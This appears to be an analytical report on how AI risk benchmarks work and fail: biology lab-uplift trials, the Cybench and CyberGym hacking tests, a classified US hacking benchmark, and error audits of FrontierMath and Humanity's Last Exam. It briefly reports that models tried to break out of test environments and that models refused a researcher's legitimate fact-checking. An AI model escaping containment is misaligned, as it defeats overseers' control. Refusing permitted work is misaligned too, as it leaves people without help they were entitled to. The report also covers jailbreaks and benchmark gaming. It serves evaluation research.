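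In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the trial's outcome. The median prediction was 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with models. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%. They overestimated the internet-only group too, so they may have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner.

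### Why the two trials disagree

Both trials used models from about the same period, so newer models can't explain the difference. The natural explanation is that models help with thinking but not with manual work, and some of the laboratory evidence fits this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show what sterile technique or a healthy cell culture looks like.

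But cell culture depends heavily on manual technique, and more than half of the control group managed it. DNA assembly caused more trouble, and its first step, choosing which pieces of DNA to join, can be done entirely on a computer. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND. The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made bench skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench was closer to 41% (12 of 29) than 21% (12 of 56).

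The higher figure may overstate the novices' ability, because those who chose correctly could also have been the more careful workers. Still, the reanalysis makes it hard to attribute the whole result to poor manual skill. The models often gave bad advice on a written problem in a field where they had high benchmark scores.

How people asked for help probably explains some of this. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Two in five participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although photographs can help with troubleshooting. Heavier use didn't predict success in cell culture.

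Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle poorly written prompts better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which is plausible, but they are predicting how people will perform from tests of models. Their findings also suggest that benchmark builders could improve their tests without a laboratory by scoring models on the vague and incomplete questions that beginners ask.

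### The case that skill and equipment are the real obstacles

Sceptics argue that even perfect written advice would not help with the hardest parts of making a weapon. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera stresses that delicate procedures require muscle memory and sense memory, which people acquire from hands-on mentoring and not from reading. A weapon maker also needs a laboratory. Epoch AI, setting out this objection, notes that virologists describe suitable facilities as expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention.

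The sceptics' complaint is partly about policy. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends that policymakers work towards realistic, properly controlled tests and more precise accounts of how a model would lead to physical harm, and it warns against mandating assessments that lack a sound basis. By that standard, a benchmark score is weak evidence and the Active Site trial is a large improvement.

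SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that critics use "tacit knowledge" to cover hands-on skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, that running a protocol in the right order takes weeks to months, and that diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years. In their view, the simplest path to misuse requires only the basic skills.

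The argument depends on that last claim, which is much harder to check than the learning times. Some of their supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. They point to the roughly 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022, but those students had teachers, which Olvera says a novice lacks. The trial's control group is better evidence. Without instruction or AI, 55% of its members learned to keep cells growing within eight weeks, but fewer than 7% completed all three core tasks. So beginners can teach themselves at least one important skill fairly quickly, but getting every stage to work is much harder.

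The trial provides no comparable evidence on equipment, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials. They also split the work into separate tasks and simplified the DNA assembly. Passing every task would not show that a participant could set up a laboratory or complete a real project alone.

Many people already have access to laboratories, which is one reply to the equipment objection, but most of them aren't novices. That changes which trial would be most informative, because a model that adds little for an undergraduate might add more for a trained biologist, who can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Trials of expert teams on new designs would be harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

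Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons, and they call for benchmarks built around the steps needed for success. The Active Site result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of their claim, at least for beginners using the models of 2025. It doesn't refute the claim, because a determined attacker might work for much longer than eight weeks. Before the trial's results came out, Epoch AI had warned that laboratory studies could understate uplift because participants have too little time and motivation, and overstate it because they work in a ready-made laboratory.

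### From a score to an estimate of risk

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews the literature on what biosecurity tests of AI models measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence. The literature he reviews includes work on benchmarks, human trials, the screening of DNA orders and developers' safety policies. A benchmark score has to be combined with evidence of all the other kinds before it is much use for estimating the chance of an attack.

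In an earlier post, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), Turner compared the two February trials and concluded that the cognitive obstacles to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. The later reanalysis complicates that conclusion, since some of the laboratory failures began with bad advice. His proposed next experiment still looks right. A novice would design a procedure with AI, and trained staff or an automated "cloud laboratory" would carry it out. If that worked, the novice's lack of manual skill would matter much less, and the written tests would predict danger better than they do now.

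Safeguards can also create a gap between a model's measured ability and what an ordinary user can get from it. Nearly 90% of the participants with models in the written trial showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. In 2026, when Turner used AI agents to check facts in his review, nearly every model he tried refused at some point. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but Turner's experience shows that safeguards can obstruct legitimate work too.

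Parry and colleagues tried to quantify the last step, from laboratory success to harm. They asked their forecasters for the chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's result, the 65 who answered again lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the original survey, the full group was asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which models raised success from 5% to 25%, and the median rose to 0.7%. These are opinions about a very rare event, but they suggest that even a fivefold increase in laboratory success would raise the risk less than fivefold.

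### Time, cost and the quick proxy

A team of four took more than a year to prepare and run the trial, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026). Four new leading models came out while it was under way. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. That is enough time to run a benchmark and report the score at launch, but not to run a trial of this kind, even if a trial would tell them more.

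Money is less of an obstacle than SecureBio implied when it compared benchmarks with trials. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Benchmarks are still far cheaper to rerun, but that advantage shrinks if models pass the expert baseline within months and the builder has to write a harder test. METR considers skilled staff, especially people who can organise a trial, scarcer than money.

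It proposes running laboratory trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run in between. Benchmark builders would still decide how developers measure a new model, but the interpretation of a score would depend partly on the trial results. Industry would probably have some part in that interpretation too, since the Frontier Model Forum helped fund the Active Site trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though no authority over the design.

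A trial can wait until after a model's release only if the company can still correct a mistake. If the trial shows that the model is more dangerous than its scores indicated, a company that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards. A company that has released the model's weights for download can't recall them, so trials of those models would have to be finished before release.

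## Hacking tests from universities

Hacking is easier to test than laboratory biology because a model can do the work itself. A tester gives the model an isolated computer and a task, and a program checks whether it succeeded. Groups at Stanford and at the University of California, Berkeley have published open tests of this kind, and developers report the results in their system cards. Both tests became too easy for models within about two years, so they are useful examples for studying how long a benchmark builder's influence lasts.

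### Cybench and the fastest human team

Capture-the-flag exercises are puzzles that students and security professionals solve in competitions. The organisers hide a string, called the flag, behind a deliberate weakness in a program, a website or a cipher. Anyone who finds and exploits the weakness can read the flag and submit it as proof. The flag is an exact string, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is good enough.

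*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 of these tasks from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover six areas, including cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from the finished product). The model runs commands, reads the output and tries again until it finds the flag or reaches a limit.

Hacking was already seen as an AI risk before the Stanford team released Cybench. The team's paper cites a 2023 US executive order that treated cybersecurity as a key risk of AI and called for benchmarks. OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute were also using capture-the-flag tasks by then, but they hadn't released them, so other people couldn't easily run the same tests. Cybench gave everyone a common set of tasks.

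Cybench also includes a measure of difficulty. Competition organisers often assign points to a puzzle before anyone has tried it, so the points are guesses about difficulty. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford instead used the first solve time, the time the fastest human team took. It ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

The competitions had already produced the human data, so Stanford didn't have to recruit anyone for a baseline, as SecureBio had to do with virologists. The scale also made results easy to report. The best of the eight models in the 2024 paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks (7 of 40) with one attempt at each. Without step-by-step hints, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. Readers who know nothing about hacking can understand that 11-minute limit and compare it with a later model's.

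The scale is imprecise. The quickest of many teams is faster than a typical professional, and its time depends on who entered and which puzzles they tried first. The paper cautions that times from different competitions are hard to compare. There are also only 40 tasks, so each is worth 2.5 percentage points. GPT-4o's score varied between 10% and 17.5%, a difference of three tasks, when the researchers changed the software it used to enter commands and look things up. Two developers could therefore easily report different scores for equally capable models.

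The team considered whether publishing the tasks might help attackers, but concluded that similar tools were already public and that policymakers needed reproducible results. The competitions had also published detailed solutions. These probably had little effect on scores in 2024, because nearly all the successful runs by models other than Claude 3.5 Sonnet were on tasks newer than the models' training data. All 40 tasks are now old enough to be in the training data of a 2026 model, so some of the later rise in scores may come from memorized solutions.

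### CyberGym and flaws in real software

*CyberGym* (2025), by Wang, Shi and colleagues at Berkeley, uses flaws that programmers introduced by accident, whereas a puzzle's author plants the weakness and knows that a solution exists. Its 1,507 flaws come from 188 open-source projects and were taken from the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs large amounts of random input until something breaks. The projects' maintainers had already repaired all of these flaws.

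In the main version of the test, the model receives the code from before the repair and a short description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. The scoring program checks that the input crashes the old software but not the repaired software, which shows that the model found the right flaw. Easier versions of the test give the model more information, and the hardest gives it only the code.

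CyberGym does not report how long each task takes a human. It cites other research in which experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report, but that is a single average for a different set of flaws. This makes a CyberGym score harder to explain to a layperson than a Cybench score, but the CyberGym score is more precise. If we treat each benchmark's tasks as a sample from a larger pool of similar tasks, the score of a model that solves half of them has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points on Cybench and about 2.5 on CyberGym.

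A more important difference is that CyberGym led to the discovery of flaws that weren't part of the benchmark. Some of the inputs that models produced also crashed the current version of the software, which meant they had hit flaws nobody had reported. After a wider search of 431 projects, Wang and colleagues counted 34 previously unknown flaws and reported them to the maintainers. Models were finding these flaws when even the best scored only about 20% on the benchmark, so a low score is less reassuring here than in biology, where critics and builders agreed that it is fairly reassuring.

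The test still covers only part of hacking. It looks for errors in how programs handle memory, mostly in software written in C and C++. This is a sensible place to start, because industry reports cited in the paper attribute more than 70% of high-severity flaws to such errors. But crashing a program falls far short of taking control of it, and even further short of getting through a company's network.

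### How quickly the scores rose

Anthropic has reported results from both tests. A later revision of the CyberGym paper also names the system cards of two Chinese model families, Moonshot's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM. The aggregator LLM Stats lists a score of 39% for xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking on its *CyBench* page. Anthropic's models have the most complete series of scores. The table's first scores for each test come from the two papers. Most of the later Cybench figures come from hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, and the later CyberGym figures come from a leaderboard by Tech Jacks Solutions.

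| Model | Date of test or release | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 17.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | – | 17.9% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 2025 | – | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 55% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 89% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 96% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100% | – |
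| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% | 83.1% |

The 55% comes from TakeOverBench's *Cyber-offense* page, which still showed it as the top score after six months without an update. Opus 4.5 had reached 89% by then. Anyone who relied on that public tracker would have thought models could still improve a lot on the test.

The number of attempts also matters. According to AI World, Opus 4.6 reached about 100% when a task counted as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded, and Mythos Preview was the first to reach that score with one attempt per task. The notes on the April card, however, list both models at 100% for single attempts. Scores based on 30 attempts can be much higher than scores based on one. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each try, its chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A task that it solves one time in ten has about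 a 96% chance of counting as solved after 30 tries.

On either account, Cybench lasted about 18 months, though its builders had hoped it would stay relevant for years. Anthropic described the test as saturated in its system card for Opus 4.6, and repeated the scores and that conclusion in the April card.

CyberGym's position is less clear. Tech Jacks Solutions warns that the paper's scores come from a subset of 300 tasks, while Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on all 1,507. The difference in task sets can't explain much of a rise from 22% to 83%, because a model's score on a fair sample of 300 would usually be within about five points of its full score. Differences in the software around the model and in how long it may keep trying could matter more.

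In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst argues that the main version of the test is already saturated. It says some of the remaining failures don't cleanly reflect a lack of ability, so a test can stop being informative well below 100%. That is right in principle, but Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, which means it failed to reproduce about 255 flaws. When the Berkeley team checked 300 of the test's descriptions by hand, 96% were good enough. If the rest are similar, poor descriptions would account for only about 60 of the 255 failures. Other defects may account for more, but I wouldn't assume that defects in the test explain all of them.

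Scores near the maximum have already misled people. Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview were close to saturated. This made the two models look similar, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing working attacks. Some testers had also used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, which further narrowed the apparent gap. Private tests can saturate too. The Decoder reports that the same two models saturated the UK AI Security Institute's private suite of hacking tasks.

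### The complaint of July 2026

On July 7, 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported that the industry was already replacing its public hacking tests. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said that his company's AI agents had passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, and that by the last quarter of 2025 the company considered these tests "totally saturated" and "useless".

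The scores support only part of that. Opus 4.5, released that quarter, solved 89% of Cybench but only about half of CyberGym. Armadin had given its agents extra training and help from human experts, so they may well have outperformed an ordinary model. The company also sells AI-run security testing, which gives it a commercial reason to rate free alternatives poorly. By April 2026, though, his description was much more accurate.

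Slater also objects that, whatever the scores, the public tests measure only the fundamentals and are very far from showing whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. The Cybench paper had similarly noted two years earlier that each puzzle usually tests one skill, while a real attack may link several weaknesses. Slater wants tests that involve longer attacks in realistic settings and record how much effort and money an attack takes.

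Such tests are harder for a university to provide. Stanford could publish a set of puzzles and let developers run them, but a realistic network costs more to build and maintain. It also needs strong containment, because Slater's company has seen models try to break out of their test environments. The shift he describes will probably favor companies and governments over academic groups.

### What developers use instead

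Anthropic kept testing for hacking after it decided that Cybench was saturated and no longer useful. Dropping the domain would have been strange, since a perfect score on a hacking test is a reason to investigate further.

Anthropic now uses several other kinds of evidence. *It was in the system card*, by the blogger onyxdigital, describes Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 5, which includes a private suite from Irregular on which even Mythos 5 solved fewer than half the challenges on average. The card also has an evaluation called OSS-Fuzz, which is the name of the Google service that supplied CyberGym's flaws. The shared name is weak evidence of Berkeley's influence, because the service was public long before CyberGym. Anthropic also enters Claude in live hacking competitions, where it can compare the model with students and professionals, much as Cybench uses competition results. However,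 the organisers of live competitions write new puzzles each time, and Anthropic controls which results to report.

Developers are also working on shared tests. Around the beginning of July, according to Axios, Anthropic said it was creating a standard benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to judge the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's refusals. The benchmark would help them compare failures of their safeguards, but it wouldn't replace a test of how well a model can hack.

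University builders have responded with harder tests. In June 2026 the Berkeley group published a successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem et al., 2026). It has 920 real flaws from 139 projects, and a model has to find each flaw, demonstrate it and write the repair. The benchmarking company Vals AI has also built a test on CyberGym's method, but in its version the model doesn't get a description of the flaw. So a builder can keep some influence over measurement after its test's scores stop being useful, if others copy the design.

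Cybench's use of human time as a yardstick has also survived, though later testers may or may not have taken the idea from Stanford. The UK institute tracks the length of hacking task that a model can complete with 80% reliability. According to The Decoder, the institute's chart runs from six minutes to four days.

### The classified benchmark

The US government chose a test that outsiders can't inspect. An executive order of June 2, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies until August 1 to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced hacking abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models qualify.

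Developers of qualifying models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. Giving this access is voluntary, and the order rules out a compulsory licence. In Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute pointed out that companies can't refuse the label even if they don't take part, because the NSA assigns it using a test they can't see or contest.

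The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials wouldn't describe the contents or say when companies would start using it. The next day, staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended a briefing in Washington, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the same day that the government planned to share the details only with participating companies. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered.

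A framework can be finished without a working benchmark. In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all models, but Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his remarks didn't establish that the programme was fully operating. The White House had also told developers that it would leave out open-weight models, although testing before release matters most for those models.

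On December 6, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several. He didn't say what part the classified benchmark played. The government had been able to hold models back without the benchmark. In June, before the benchmark was due, the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market temporarily.

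The intervention that VandeHei describes in most detail started with disclosures by AI developers rather than a test score. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, and the administration asked them to pause that work.

The public may also see less of the government's other testing. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Senator Budd's office also addressed the reported pause in a *CAISI Letter* (2026).

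Under this arrangement the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider with the right expertise could catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, serve as independent assessors. University researchers would then have some say in how the government measures hacking, but they couldn't publish the tasks or the scores as Stanford and Berkeley did.

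## General capability tests from Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety

Two widely used outside tests measure general capability rather than any particular danger. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of academic questions on more than a hundred subjects. Its rules barred contributors from submitting anything related to weapons of mass destruction.

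FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam influence how capable people think a model is, and safety decisions depend partly on that, though neither test adds a class of harm to a developer's list. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) says that accurate measurement matters for decisions under the company's safety framework, and that flawed tests can misrepresent a safety case, which is a developer's argument that a model is safe enough to release. Both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam turned out to contain many flawed questions.

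### How FrontierMath works

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, which Epoch AI sorts into four tiers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The current version has 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI has published only twelve of these problems.

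Software marks the answers. A model can reason at length and run Python code, using up to a million tokens (the short chunks of text that models process). It then submits a small program that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. The program has 30 seconds to run, and the model gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise. Marking this way is consistent and takes little human work, but a model that finds the right answer by calculation and pattern-spotting gets the same credit as one that could prove it.

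When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised tier and solved the last problem that had defeated every model, the technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI normally excludes the two public problems among the tier's 43, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 41.

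The improvement seems to extend beyond the test to mathematicians' own work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that mathematicians acknowledged using AI in 25% of new preprints in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and credited it with a substantial research contribution in 6%. Some of that rise may be because they have become more willing to admit using AI.

Mathematical ability can also become a security concern. For example, the US administration asked developers to pause work relevant to breaking encryption, but by VandeHei's account it did so after the companies' own disclosures. Outsiders might have gotten a general hint of such progress from a FrontierMath score, though the test isn't about encryption.

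### OpenAI's funding and access

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming its sponsor, OpenAI. Their agreement required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before naming it, and OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing its o3 model that December. Epoch AI then disclosed the partnership but didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them. After contributors and other researchers raised concerns, Epoch AI explained those terms in early 2025 in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

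OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had all 300 statements and the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was still finalizing as a held-out set. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

Part of the dispute was about consent. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying or who would get their work, and some might have refused to help an AI company. Epoch AI conceded that the agreement hadn't stopped it from telling them the sponsor was an AI company.

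The other part was about whether OpenAI's scores could be trusted. Epoch AI staff said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. But a developer can benefit from private access without training on the problems, by testing successive versions of a model on them and keeping the changes that raise the score. The held-out set offers some protection against memorized answers, because a model that had memorized them would do worse on the 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked. It offers less protection against repeated testing, which could raise scores on both sets of problems. Those gains might be real improvements in mathematics, but OpenAI would still have had a better guide for making them than its competitors.

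Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists paid or collaborative work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, although it gives no amounts for these projects and may omit those under $30,000. Epoch AI also says there that it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before accepting a partner.

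Disclosing a conflict of interest lets readers account for it, but the terms of the agreement still affected who controlled measurement. The company that commissioned FrontierMath, an outside benchmark, could run it privately and could block rivals from doing the same. A citation of FrontierMath in a system card is therefore weaker evidence of a nonprofit's influence than it appears to be.

### The FrontierMath audit

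In May 2026 Epoch AI said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, and that it thought most of the flags were right. On June 12, after human review, it released a second version that addressed errors in 147 of the original 350 problems (42%). It had corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed five from Tiers 1–3 and seven from Tier 4. Experts had vetted the original problems, and the benchmark had been in use for a year and a half.

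Mistakes in an answer key limit how high a model can score. If all 19 faulty problems in the original Tier 4 were impossible to get right, the highest possible score was 31 out of 50, or 62%, and no model could have approached 98% until Epoch AI fixed the test. But the correction accounts for very little of the rise since July 2025. On the same assumption, a model that scored 5% on the old tier solved about 8% of the sound problems, and GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly all of them.

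The audit probably changed models' scores much more than their ranking, because a wrong answer key usually lowers every strong model's score. The evidence comes from Humanity's Last Exam, which outsiders have corrected and rescored.

OpenAI was connected to the audit too, since Epoch AI's list of engagements with the company includes a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026. OpenAI had good reason to want an accurate test, and correcting the errors raises the highest score any model can achieve. Still, few people outside the two organizations could have done the work, because few others had access to the problems.

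Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a successor without an answer key, which could contain errors. Models must instead prove or disprove 68 unsolved conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, writing their proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for a score of 3%. Nobody had published solutions to these, so the model couldn't have memorized them. This makes it more likely that its high score on Tier 4 also reflects real ability. The benchmark could still contain errors if a conjecture was mistranslated into Lean.

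### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 public questions produced by nearly 1,000 contributors. About 41% are on mathematics. Each question has a short exact answer or at least five options, and another model marks the responses. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and kept a private set of questions to detect models that had been fitted to the public ones. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. GPT-5, released after the questions were public, scored 25.3%.

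Contributors could submit only questions that leading models got wrong, with a small allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. This kept the test hard, but it also favored questions with incorrect answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail, and the question passes the filter.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to find such questions, of which about 13,000 succeeded. If, for illustration, the contributor's answer was wrong in only 5% of the attempts, or 3,500, and all of those succeeded, they would make up 27% of the 13,000. Human reviewers then narrowed the set, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify every solution in full. The Decoder reports that the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

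Estimates of the final error rate differ. Phan and colleagues audited two samples of 200 questions, fixing problems as they went, and estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers. FutureHouse, which built LAB-Bench, concluded that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading according to the published literature. Phan and colleagues put the figure for biology, chemistry and health at about 18% when several experts discussed each question, and at 25% when they counted every answer that at least one expert disputed. They argue that a lone reviewer can miss an old paper or misjudge a question based on unpublished laboratory experience. This is fair for some questions, but an answer that outsiders can't verify is a weak basis for scoring a model.

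The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers every question. The team worked at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. One of the faulty questions concerned a technique in which a small, fast model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The question was how often the larger model would accept the draft if both were the same model. In theory the answer is exactly 100% of the time, but the official answer was less than 100%, on the grounds that there are small numerical differences in how chips do the calculation.

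These counts overstate the test's scoring problems. Many revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The team also put questions from hard-to-verify subjects, such as the humanities, in the uncertain group, so that group partly reflects the limits of the auditors' expertise.

The change in scores gives a better idea of how many questions had errors serious enough to affect scoring. Models gained about 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where the problem or the answer had changed, and most gained 8 to 10 on the full text-only set. Dividing the second gain by the first suggests that about a quarter of the questions had such errors. This is close to FutureHouse's estimate for two subjects and well above the 15.4% that the builders reported for the whole test.

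| Auditor | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | FrontierMath, all 350 problems | 42% corrected or removed |
| Phan and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam, samples | 15.4% expert disagreement |
| FutureHouse, as reported by The Decoder | Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | About 29% wrong or misleading |
| Zhai and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam, all 2,500 questions | 27% accepted, 46% revised, 28% uncertain |
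| OpenAI | SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test | About 30% of tasks broken |

The revision hardly changed the order of the models. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and stayed first, and Grok 4.1 rose from 19.9% to 29.0% and stayed last. The only change in the order of the seven models in the results table was that two tied models separated by less than a point. Some gaps narrowed. GPT-5.2 went from seven points behind Gemini 3 Pro to five.

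There are two reasons for caution about these results. First, Zhai and colleagues had leading models attempt each question eight times and used the answers to help identify faulty questions. Experts made the final decisions, but corrections may still have moved the answer key towards responses that models tend to give, which would inflate the new scores. Second, Alibaba's own models were in the comparison. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, slightly less than most of its competitors, so there is no sign that the revision favoured it.

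Correcting faulty questions can change how models rank on other tests. *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a method for finding such questions. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions the method flagged were faulty. In one case, fixing them changed a model's rank.

How much these errors matter for safety depends on how the developer uses the score. To check whether a new model is more capable than an older one it judged safe enough to release, a company only needs the test to rank the two correctly. The score itself has to be accurate if the company compares it with a fixed threshold. If a quarter of the answer key is wrong, a model could score below an 80% threshold however much it knew, which would make it look safer than it is.

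### Epoch AI's Benchmark Reviews

Researchers had begun grading other people's benchmarks before these audits. *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study, scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria. It found large differences in quality, even among tests that developers and policymakers rely on. Most benchmarks scored highest on design and lowest on implementation.

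Epoch AI made this kind of assessment a regular service with Benchmark Reviews, which it announced on October 8, 2026, as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality (Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Two weeks later, it reported that it had graded one benchmark as Verified and three as Flawed, and that too little information had been supplied for a verdict on four others (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

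A public grade could change what developers report, since citing a test marked Flawed invites questions, but it is too early to know whether it will. Epoch AI would be judging tests that compete with its own, and it has worked for several of the companies that cite those tests. Its correction of FrontierMath counts in its favour, because it published an embarrassing result about its best-known product.

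Tests in dangerous domains will be the hardest for reviewers to check. FutureHouse and Alibaba could check Humanity's Last Exam because anyone can download the questions. SecureBio, for good reasons, shares most of its virology questions only with approved users, so an outside auditor would need its cooperation. Two general benchmarks had errors in roughly a quarter or more of their questions even after many experts had reviewed them, and it would be optimistic to assume that restricted tests have far fewer.

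Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, thinks they are fundamentally broken but fixable. Quanta Magazine's article about him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), gives examples of how much a single test can matter. In 1987, a Pentagon speech benchmark showed that advanced AI couldn't beat simple statistical methods, which helped bring on a long slump in funding. In 2012, another benchmark, ImageNet, helped revive the field.

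### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

Individual benchmarks contain errors, become saturated and cover different groups of models. Epoch AI deals with some of this by combining many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

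This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point. Epoch AI looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the scores it has, though many are missing.

The table shows an example with invented numbers. Both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, but one has a difficulty of 150 and the other 175.

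| Invented model | Capability | Expected score, easier benchmark | Expected score, harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
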